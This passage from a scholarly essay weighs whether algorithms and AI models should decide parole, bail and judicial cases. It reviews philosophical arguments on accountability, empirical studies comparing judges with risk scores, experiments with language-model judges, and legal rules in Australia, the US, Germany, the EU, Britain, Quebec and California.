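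Schmitz and Bryson start from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy. Officials carry out instructions they may disagree with and, as long as they comply, take little or no personal blame for the results. Responsibility passes up a chain that ends with elected politicians. This works only if the people in the chain mind losing their jobs or their liberty. Schmitz and Bryson argue that an AI system cannot take a place in this chain, because its operators can erase its memory or switch off its response to penalties. They would treat the system as part of the institution's structure, like a written procedure, which affects what officials do but isn't answerable for anything.

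They propose that agencies keep clear and just lines of human accountability, make sure people can verify a system's outputs, and not use AI where it would undermine the faithful execution of the law or the long-term stability of the state. The accountable people must have some discretion and something to lose, because otherwise they are only there to take the blame.

The rule about verification is hard to apply to parole. Schmitz and Bryson give the example of a system that highlights disputed points in two documents, which a reader can check. A parole board member cannot check whether a prisoner with a moderate score would reoffend if released, and if he stays in prison, nobody will find out. She can only look at how often released prisoners with similar scores reoffended. This may be enough for Schmitz and Bryson, who ask only for verification within a stated range of certainty, but it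 tests the scoring instrument rather than the verdict on this prisoner.

### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that a procedure for making public decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, even if there is somebody to blame for the result. He thinks growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He compares this with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts goods wherever there is shelf space. The workers know this is efficient, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's help. Danaher says citizens must be able to examine the factors behind a decision, and not merely know that the system tends to get good results. Louisiana could go some way towards this by publishing TIGER's factors and weights, though doing the same for a large language model would be much less informative. Publication would still not have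 given Alexander any part in the decision about him.

In Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zsolt Kapelner considers an extreme case in which algorithms make all political decisions, without supervision and better than people could. Some philosophers would object that nobody may exercise political power over others unless every reasonable person could accept the justification for it. Kapelner replies that this requirement protects people from being subject to someone else's will, and that the algorithms he imagines have no will, so the people they govern are not ruled by anyone.

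Kapelner still rejects the arrangement, because he thinks it would make citizens unfree. He imagines having a chip put in his brain by a scientist who then disappears. Whenever he is about to make a career decision, the chip turns off his deliberation and picks an option at random. Nobody else's will has replaced his, but he is less free because his own no longer counts. Citizens would be in the same position if machines settled all their laws.

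This argument explains how there could be a tyranny without a tyrant, but it is about who controls the laws. Louisiana's voters can still elect legislators to repeal the rule about risk scores, and a prisoner's wishes never settled whether he got parole. Kapelner warns that even partial automation can weaken democratic control. His argument is a good reason to keep that control, but a weaker reason to have a person decide every case.

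### The non-delegable core

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a "non-delegable core" of government decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. Under this proposal, a human being must be present in the act of deciding, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough. Parole decisions seem to belong in the core on several of these grounds.

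Engin and colleagues argue that a machine cannot bear responsibility, however good its answers are. Unlike Weizenbaum's argument, theirs does not rely on machines lacking wisdom. Having a second AI system check the first adds a step but still leaves no person responsible. They concede that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but reply that this improves the outputs without settling who is responsible for them. They also reject the suggestion that it is enough for people to write the rules, because rules cannot fully anticipate the cases in question. Where harms appear only across millions of decisions, as in content moderation, they call for continuous monitoring instead of a person in each decision.

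The line is very broad, since a speeding fine is also an exercise of coercive power. Engin and colleagues leave others to decide where it falls in each field. A more serious problem is that accountability does not seem to require presence. In their own description of traditional government, a minister was responsible for every decision made under his authority, and he cannot have been present for most of them. The better argument for presence is that some cases need judgment that no rule could supply beforehand. But that argument, like Kant's and McDowell's, is about what judging involves, not who is accountable.

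Another of Engin and colleagues' principles is that governing authority is legitimate only if identifiable human beings, whom others can sanction or remove, are accountable for it, and if people can trace it back to those it represents. They list delegating to algorithms without any human presence as one way this can fail. They mention Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government gradually removed human review of automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

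### Answering for a verdict

If every verdict must be one person's moral judgment, we have to give up boards and appeal courts. We can keep them and still require that identifiable people be answerable for each verdict. A board can meet this requirement even when it releases a man whom every member would have kept in prison, as long as the members take responsibility for the result and can explain how they reached it.

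For someone to be answerable for a verdict, they must be able to give reasons that concern this prisoner, and to change the verdict if those reasons turn out to be bad. Having their name on the letter is not enough. Louisiana's rule fails this test because nobody who applied it to Alexander could have made an exception for him.

The weaker claim cannot cover every decision an office makes, since nobody answers for each application of a minimum driving age. It is most plausible where the verdict depends on what a particular person deserves or whether he has changed, because a general rule does not settle those questions. Under this claim, a machine can still do much of the work, as long as somebody can examine its conclusion and reject it.

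## What if the system decides better than people do?

A person who can overrule a machine can also overrule it when it is right. If a system makes fewer mistakes than a parole board, insisting on the board keeps some people in prison who should have been released, and releases others who then hurt someone. Defenders of human judgment have to explain why keeping the board is worth these extra mistakes.

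Suppose a state has 10,000 parole cases a year. Its board gets 15% of them wrong, and an automated system would get 10% wrong. Keeping the board would then mean 1,500 wrong decisions a year instead of 1,000.

These 500 are a difference between two totals, not a particular group of people. If the board's mistakes and the system's are unrelated, both go wrong in the same 150 cases. Switching to the system would spare 1,350 people a mistake and impose a new one on 850 whom the board would have judged correctly. It also matters what kinds of mistake they are. They might divide like this:

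| | Wrongly refused | Wrongly released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Board** | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| **System** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Here the system makes fewer mistakes than the board but keeps 300 more people in prison who should be free. If a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful release, the board does less harm. Under Blackstone's ratio, which makes a wrongful refusal ten times as bad, the board's mistakes add up to 6,000 units of harm and the system's to 8,200. So a lower error rate doesn't guarantee less harm, though the system would still do less harm with most other divisions of the mistakes or a low enough ratio.

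### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained professionals' predictions with those of a simple statistical rule, on questions such as who would do well in training and who would break parole. In nearly all of them the rule did as well as the professionals or better. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons and found the statistical method about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the professionals were clearly better in at most 16%.

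One reason is that a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, whereas a person may weigh it differently when tired or after an upsetting case. Meehl did allow for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he nearly always does, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But people who are free to override a formula tend to make exceptions too often.

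### What the people in jail would have done

Courts are harder to study. When a judge keeps a man in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether he would have turned up in court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions select which outcomes we see. We can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, since the judge may have jailed them for something the record leaves out.

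Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a way around much of this problem in a 2018 study of bail in New York, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe in *Man and Machine* as part of a review of the evidence on risk scores. The study relied on courts having assigned cases at random to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. Their defendants are alike on average, and we know how all 90 of those the lenient judge released behaved. We can therefore let an algorithm pick ten of those 90 to jail, then compare how many of the remaining 80 got into trouble with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

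In their simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime, which mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the risk range, not just the next riskiest. Judges also seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge, releasing high-risk defendants accused of something minor and jailing low-risk ones accused of something serious.

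Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide where they made such mistakes would be an improvement. Whether it should make every decision depends on how one weighs jailing people against the risk of releasing them.

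### When judges overrule a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw an algorithm's score before deciding, and they went against its recommendation in 18% of cases. The researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look unskilled.

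Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than chance at deciding when to override it. Overall, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The 10% who beat the algorithm apparently did so by making good use of information it did not have. In a survey, these judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

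Angelova and colleagues could reach these findings despite the selective labels problem only because judges were assigned almost at random. If they had relied instead on best-case and worst-case assumptions about the jailed defendants, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

This is strong evidence against a certain kind of human decision. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The evidence doesn't show how well they would have done if they had listened to the defendant. Public pressure did not help, though. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but that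 defendants' misconduct changed little.

A field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the officials who set bail a risk score in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The officials moved somewhat towards its recommendations. But *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers' best guess is that the score did not distinguish risky defendants from safe ones very well, and that bail made little difference. They estimated that about 95% of defendants would have behaved the same way whatever the officials decided.

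The statistician Kosuke Imai and his co-authors used interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial to estimate how the score would have done by itself (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). They found that following the score alone would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it than the human decisions did. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, anyone who thinks unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date should prefer the human decision. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence clearly favoured the score. A language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the human decision-makers when given only the same facts.

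Llama 3 is now an old model, but a newer one might not predict much better from a dozen facts about a person's age and record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older formulas, perhaps because court records contain so little useful information. If we pick one defendant who went on to misbehave and one who did not, existing pretrial scores rate the first as riskier only about 64% to 73% of the time.

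There is less evidence about parole. In 2017 the criminologist Richard Berk reported that machine-learning forecasts did not seem to change how many prisoners Pennsylvania's parole board released, though they did seem to change which ones, and rearrests fell. So the 500 extra mistakes are a realistic possibility, but a board can't assume that the system it is offered is a good one.

### Judges who disagree

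Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021) that organisations worry about bias and overlook noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. In one example, 208 federal judges read the same 16 imaginary cases. Only three cases produced unanimous agreement on whether to send the offender to prison.

By a standard formula, the average squared error of a set of judgments is bias² + noise². Suppose the right sentence for some crime is five years. A court that always gives six years has a bias of one year and no noise, so its error is 1. In another court, half the judges give three years and half give seven. Its average sentence is right, so it has no bias, but its noise, measured by the standard deviation, is two years. Its error is therefore 4, which makes it much worse than the first court by this measure.

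We can detect noise without knowing the right sentence. If one judge gives three years and another gives seven on the same facts, at least one of them is wrong, unless Winch's view of Captain Vere applies to sentencing. The machine's defenders can therefore argue for it beyond forecasting. In New York, a model trained only to predict what the judges would do reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it copied their general policy and left out the noise. A model of how a parole board usually treats remorse might treat it better than the board does on a bad day.

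The argument works only if the board's departures from its usual pattern are noise. Some will be, but others may happen because a member has noticed an unusual fact that makes the pattern a poor guide to that case, or has decided to be merciful.

Noise can also protect people when hearings are repeated. Suppose a board wrongly refuses 15% of the prisoners who ought to go home, and its mistakes at different hearings are unrelated. After two hearings, only 2.25% of those prisoners are still inside. If a system wrongly refuses 10% and nothing relevant in their files changes, all 10% are still inside after the second hearing. But repeated hearings also give the board more chances to release prisoners who ought to stay. If it wrongly releases 15% of those still inside at each hearing, it will have released nearly 28% after two, while a system that wrongly releases 10% at the first hearing and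 repeats its decisions at the second will have released only 10%.

Even a consistent system may decide cases differently from other systems. Language models, for example, differ in how they treat breaches of contract. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner, who works for a legal software company, concludes that choosing a model is now a legal judgment. If each court chose its own model, people would again get different answers in different courtrooms.

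### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges who had decided the same imaginary appeal, from an international war-crimes case, in an earlier experiment. In the four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or not, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or did not. Whether the defendant was sympathetic influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which was strongly affected by precedent, much as law students had been. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, with little success.

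In the later experiment, judges and AI models had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, though some other models did not. However, the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error. In some versions, the law set a flexible standard instead of a strict rule, so a judge who departed from the expected answer may have been using the discretion the standard allowed.

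Posner does not think these results show the models are better judges. In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago, he pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Judges have always responded to more than rules, he argued, but their published opinions mostly leave this out. A model trained on those opinions learns how judges say they decide, which differs from how they actually decide. He added that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and that judges work within a complicated set of institutions that would be hard to replicate.

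The comparison with students is less damaging than it sounds, because we might keep students off the bench for their inexperience rather than for following precedent. Sympathy also may not have made the judges wiser. A parole board member who feels for a prisoner because he is plainly sorry may be responding to something that matters, but if she feels for him because he reminds her of her nephew, the next prisoner could fairly complain. Posner's experiments do not show which kind of sympathy the judges felt. Posner and Saran say that whether the model was the better judge may depend less on AI's progress than on old disputes about what judges are for.

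Applying one rule to a short set of facts is also a small part of legal work. micro1's *LegalReasonBench*, a late-2026 test, uses longer and more realistic legal matters. In its original round, the best two models scored just over 50%, and no model met every criterion on any matter. Models have improved so quickly that these results may soon be out of date.

Posner expects judges to use AI quietly rather than be replaced by it. For cases so close that they could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A coin flip is equally accurate whoever makes it, so accuracy can't be his reason.

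### What counts as a mistake

The bail studies were possible because bail judges have a narrow aim that researchers can measure. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* contrasts this with sentencing, where judges have several aims that are hard to measure, such as the balance between retribution and mercy. Parole falls between the two. If a parole board releases a man, researchers can check its forecast of whether he will reoffend, but no later event will show whether he had served long enough for his crime.

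In using the figures of 15% and 10%, we assumed that we already knew which decisions were right. McGrath's point about moral advisers applies to verdicts about what people deserve, because nobody could check the record of those verdicts without relying on somebody's moral judgment. Even a release followed by a new crime need not have been a mistake. If a board is right to accept a 20% risk of reoffending, it is right to release all the prisoners at that level of risk, even though about one in five of them will reoffend.

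A board's verdicts can still be criticised. We don't need a complete moral theory to know that a member decided badly if she read the wrong file or was harsher towards black prisoners. And as Sliwa's reply to McGrath suggests, the lack of an independent check is no reason to prefer the board's verdicts to the system's. The 500 mistakes could be real even if we couldn't count them.

A state could divide the work between the system and the board. Suppose bad forecasts cause 400 of the board's 500 extra mistakes. The board could avoid these by treating the system's forecast as settled, as a court might treat a blood test, and then deciding for itself what to do. Angelova and colleagues' findings suggest that the board would have to resist adjusting the forecast, because most judges who adjusted it made it worse. The board would also need a procedure for "broken legs", the unusual facts that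 the system doesn't take into account but that make its forecast wrong.

### Eighteen days in prison

If the system really is more accurate than people, even about what someone deserves, several arguments for human judgment no longer hold, because they were only about error. Paar (2026), for example, argues that AI lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify its conclusions. To the extent that these failings matter because they lead to wrong decisions, a system that decided better would answer the objection. It would also answer the worries that a model will make mistakes in unfamiliar cases, or that statistical methods will give the wrong result for an unusual person. These are reasons to test a system, but not to reject one that passes. Enoch's argument about moral risk would then favour using the machine.

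Other arguments do not depend on the system making mistakes, so greater accuracy cannot refute them. A prisoner may still be owed recognition respect from someone who considers his case. Somebody should still be answerable to him, and he may still want to express his remorse to a person who could show him mercy. If Gaita and Sparrow are right, a verdict that no person stands behind is still not a moral judgment. But the system's accuracy can still outweigh these arguments. A prisoner might prefer an output that releases him to a person's moral judgment that keeps him in prison.

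Arguments about what is good for the people who judge are weaker here. Vallor may be right that officials who hand over their decisions will lose a skill that is part of good character. But if a parole board wrongly kept a man in prison for another year, it would be hard to justify that to him by saying that the board needed to maintain its skill.

We can roughly weigh the arguments that concern the prisoner himself against the extra time he would spend in prison if the board decided his case. Assume that every mistake is a wrongful refusal, that each one adds a year in prison, and that no prisoner knows in advance whether he will be wrongly refused. The board's extra five percentage points of error then add an average of 0.05 × 365 days, or about 18 days, to each prisoner's time. Some prisoners might accept 18 more days to have a person decide their case, if that person were a board member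 who had read the file and would listen to them. Hardly any would accept them for a five-minute video hearing whose result the judge had already settled. If the gap in accuracy were one percentage point, the average would be less than four extra days, and if it were thirty points, about 110.

No one serves the average of 18 extra days. Five hundred people each serve an extra year, and everyone else gets a human decision without serving any extra time. Someone who thinks a human decision is a right may object to weighing it against time in prison at all, but those 500 could make the same objection about their freedom. A state might let each prisoner choose whether a person or the system decides, as Susienka seems willing to do. That would respect the prisoner's view of what he is owed, but anyone he might harm if wrongly released would have no say in the choice.

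## Which decisions does the law reserve for human beings?

Legislatures and courts usually set general rules on whether a person or a machine will decide, and these rules serve different purposes. Some concern whether an official has made a decision at all. Others protect an official's discretion, the person whose case it is, or the office of the judge. A rule's purpose affects how long it is likely to last, and rules meant to prevent mistakes will be the first to look unnecessary as machines improve.

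### A letter that nobody read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia came close to adopting the constitutive claim, and the result was hard on the taxpayer. Mr Pintarich had filed several tax returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer discussed the request with both men, then typed some details into a template. A computer system used it to produce a letter, which the officer did not read before it went out. The letter said that the tax office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said that the letter was a mistake, and cancelled only a small part of the interest.

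Both sides accepted that if the letter was a decision to cancel the interest, the tax office could not decide the question again. All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But Pintarich lost, because two of them held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. In their view, such a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, because he believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so much.

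Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that officials usually think before they decide, but said that this might soon be "an artefact of the past". Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and under a federal statute on business names, a computer program's decision counted as the agency's own. Kerr would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether people outside the agency would take the letter for a decision. He thought that an official who dictates a letter, gets back a garbled version and signs it unread has still made a decision, although not the one he intended.

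The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare. That was optimistic, because the officer's own evidence was that the office had hundreds of template letters. Australia's High Court refused permission to appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article about the case, argues for a more flexible and modern reading of the word "decision".

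In *Pintarich*, a rule similar to the constitutive claim let the state go back on its word, so the claim may not protect people from machines. Suppose a parole authority's computer sends a prisoner a letter granting him release. On the majority's approach, the authority might be able to say that nobody had decided to release him. If the computer sends him a refusal, he may be unable to challenge it, because Australian courts review decisions and there may be none to review. He could ask a court to make the authority decide, but he would stay in prison while he waited.

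The majority said that their general account of deciding might not apply to every issue. They discussed an earlier case in which two organisations applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. When the local council granted one application, it also refused the other, even if nobody there had thought about refusing it. So Australian law already recognised some decisions made without a mental process.

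### A ruling allegedly made by AI

In August 2026 a US federal court in Nevada reached what looks like the opposite result in *Phillips v. Parlade*. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the state judge in his divorce case, who had denied five of his motions together. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade ruled that the motions lacked a heading that the local rules require. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters, and took the error as proof that the judge had left the whole decision to AI.

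No court has found that Parlade used AI. Berman's *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* points out that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. Phillips was also a poor plaintiff for a test case. In its *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counts this as at least his tenth federal suit over alleged misconduct connected with the state courts, and he had won none of the others.

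American judges are immune from suits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling made "wholly" by AI, without any human thought, could not be a judicial act. The court considered what kind of act the ruling was, without investigating how Parlade had reached it, and held that issuing a ruling in a pending case is clearly a normal judicial function. So she would be immune even if the allegation were true.

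Judges' immunity from being sued does not mean they may let AI decide their cases. Immunity also covers judges who rule out of spite, which they are not allowed to do. Its purpose is to stop disappointed litigants from suing the judge when they could appeal. The Australian court was instead deciding whether the tax office had already used its power to cancel the interest. The two rulings are therefore compatible, and neither settles in general whether a decision needs a mind. The state won both cases, against Pintarich because no official had thought about the interest, and against Phillips because it made no difference whether the judge had thought about his motions.

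An Austrian statute requires a human being to approve each official decision. According to explanatory notes published by the Austrian Parliament, this approval is an act of official will in the individual case, which rules out full automation. The same notes propose allowing fully automated written decisions because they could make procedures much more efficient. By May 2026 the proposal was a government bill, the Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026). If an official decision by its nature required a human will, parliament could not change that by amending a procedural code. The Austrian government seems to regard the requirement as a useful formality that the law could do without.

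### Where German officials have a choice

German law reserves some decisions for people because of the kind of thinking they require. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows an authority to issue an official decision entirely by machine only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for assessment. A city has discretion when it may order an owner to pull down an illegal shed but doesn't have to. An examiner has room for assessment when she decides whether an essay was adequate, because courts largely leave that judgment to her.

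*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) explains that parliament added the section in 2017 and that authorities have rarely used it. The main examples are broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. Lawyers also cite traffic lights, whose signals count as official orders to drivers under German law. On one interpretation, parliament wanted to limit full automation to simple matters that computers could handle and courts could fully review.

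This resembles Kant's argument that rules cannot apply themselves, but the section and Kant's argument do not cover exactly the same cases. Some German statutes make a decision depend on the "prevailing public interest". An official who applies this phrase has no discretion in the legal sense, since a court can fully review her reading of it. Yet she needs at least as much judgment as the official dealing with the illegal shed. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that some scholars want to extend the ban to such cases, but that nothing in the section's history supports this.

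Other German rules are looser. The tax and social security codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can easily supply such a reason by filling in a special part of the tax return. Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 drops the condition about discretion. It requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly, which is similar to the audits Huq favours, and to offer people non-digital advice and hearings.

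German law also provides for what Meehl called broken-leg cases. An authority that uses automated decisions must consider any facts a person reports that matter to the individual case and that the automated procedure would miss. Someone has to be able to recognise that such a fact matters, so even a fully automated procedure needs people available to do this.

A rule like section 35a protects whatever discretion a legislature has granted, but it does not require the legislature to grant any. Section 35a does not cover parole in Germany, because courts decide on it there, but suppose that Louisiana had adopted a similar section for its parole board. As long as board members were free to weigh a prisoner's risk score, the section would have stopped the state from replacing them with a machine. It would not have helped Calvin Alexander, because the 2024 law left officials no discretion in his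 case.

The German section does not support the constitutive claim either. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars tend to think that an automated decision without the required legal basis is unlawful but not automatically void. It may be void if the law required an official to use discretion. A 2026 reform of the Act, set out in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), deals mostly with electronic communication and leaves section 35a unchanged.

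### Rights of the person judged

European data protection law starts from the person on the receiving end. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to the moral right to a human decision that Susienka defends and Huq rejects. The GDPR does not cover decisions by public authorities about criminal penalties, so a parole case would fall under a separate directive on law enforcement. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025:

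| Law | Decisions made solely by automated means | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | People have a right not to be subject to them if the effects are legal or similarly significant, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the decision, where the basis is contract or consent |
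| **EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11** | Member states must prohibit them if they have adverse legal effects or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them | At least human intervention |
| **UK Act of 2025** | Organisations may generally make them, but face tighter limits if they use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |

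Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA could say that it had only calculated a probability, and the bank that it had made the decision itself. The EU's Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the person refused the loan might have been unable to enforce Article 22 against either company.

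Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer mention a critic who thinks the ruling may weaken people's protection. The test is now how much a person relied on the score, which is much harder to prove than whether a person took part in the decision, as the old test required. But a person could meet the old test without paying real attention to anybody's case. When some Louisiana board members refused everyone with a moderate or high risk score, the score was already the decision by the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, even though the members voted.

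The same court ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. This right fits the arguments about answerability. An automated decision can satisfy it as long as somebody can explain how the machine used the customer's data.

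Lawmakers have been moving away from the idea that a person should decide first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if one of its employees could have made the decision. Britain's Act goes further by replacing, for most decisions, the right not to have a machine decide with a right to have a person look at the result afterwards.

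The difference may be small for a customer whose loan application was wrongly rejected. It matters more on Susienka's view, because under the British approach somebody bears the moral weight of a decision only when the person affected complains, and people who have just been officially refused may not know that they can. Huq's objection to human review also applies.

### What judges say about judging

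Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act says that AI may support judges but that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and is not binding by itself. The binding part of the Act classifies as high-risk AI systems that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Developers and users of these systems will have duties such as record-keeping and human oversight.

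Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since February 2025, the EU has prohibited the use of AI systems to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. It is less clear how this would affect a tool like TIGER, which draws on criminal records. Brazil similarly bars its courts from using AI to predict reoffending from personality traits, according to Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JUDGEGPT*.

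Quebec's courts jointly issued guidelines on judges' use of generative AI in September 2026. They had begun to feel some urgency in March, after the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist. Narcity's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* reports that a judge may use generative AI to correct or translate text she has already written, or to find information in sources she specifies. She may not use it to assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome, or draft the reasons for her decision.

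The guidelines call judging "an intrinsically human function", which sounds like the constitutive claim, but they support it with several kinds of argument. One is that AI cannot understand the human and social context of a case, a claim about ability that will be harder to defend as models improve. Another is that AI has no conscience and is not accountable to anyone, which might remain true of a system that understood context perfectly. The guidelines also say that a judge cannot blame the tool for any error, which is the modest reading about responsibility. If responsibility were the only concern, the courts could have let judges use AI for anything they were prepared to answer for. Their ban on using AI to draft reasons suggests that they also think a judge has to work out the reasons herself.

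Indian judges have taken a similar position. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala told the state's lower courts never to use AI to reach findings or judgments. Arvind reports in *AI can aid judiciary but not replace judges* that Justice Vikram Nath of India's Supreme Court said AI can "never replace" judges. Nath gave the example of a case with ten accused, in which a judge may grant bail to nine and refuse the tenth, a distinction he said AI cannot make. The example is poor, because bail algorithms routinely give different defendants different scores. A better argument would be that the reasons for those differences may not be ones a judge should accept.

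Nearly every court system now says that AI may assist judges but that judges must decide. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. But the practices allowed under this rule vary widely. Ferrari and colleagues describe Chinese software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, and Brazilian courts that build their own generative AI to cope with the world's highest rate of litigation. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI must not replace judges, yet a Chinese judge may start from a draft written by AI, which Quebec's guidelines prohibit.

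### An arbitrator that both sides choose

Private arbitration is more flexible. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began to offer an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who argue their case in writing. Both must agree to use it. The system summarises their claims and lets them check the summary, then analyses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

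Whether people can waive a rule by consent helps to show what the rule is for. People can usually waive their rights, so a right to a human decision is compatible with an AI arbitrator that both parties have chosen, and Article 22 makes an exception for consent. On the constitutive claim, however, a verdict that no person has reached is not a judgment, and the parties cannot make it one by agreeing to it. They can still agree to be bound by it, as they could by a coin toss. A builder and a client who disagree about an invoice, for example, may only want a quick, fair and final answer.

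Parole is different because a prisoner has not agreed to be there and the public also has an interest in the outcome. Suppose a state offered prisoners an automated decision next week or a hearing in eight months. Many would choose the automated decision, but their choice would be better evidence of how much they mind the delay than of what they think they are owed.

### Doctors and denials of care

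California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, followed public anger about insurers' algorithms. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether a treatment is necessary. That person must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's history and circumstances.

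The law also bars an insurer's software from basing its conclusions solely on data about a group. This is close to Susienka's demand for a judgment about her own case, though insurers may still use such data if they also consider the individual patient.

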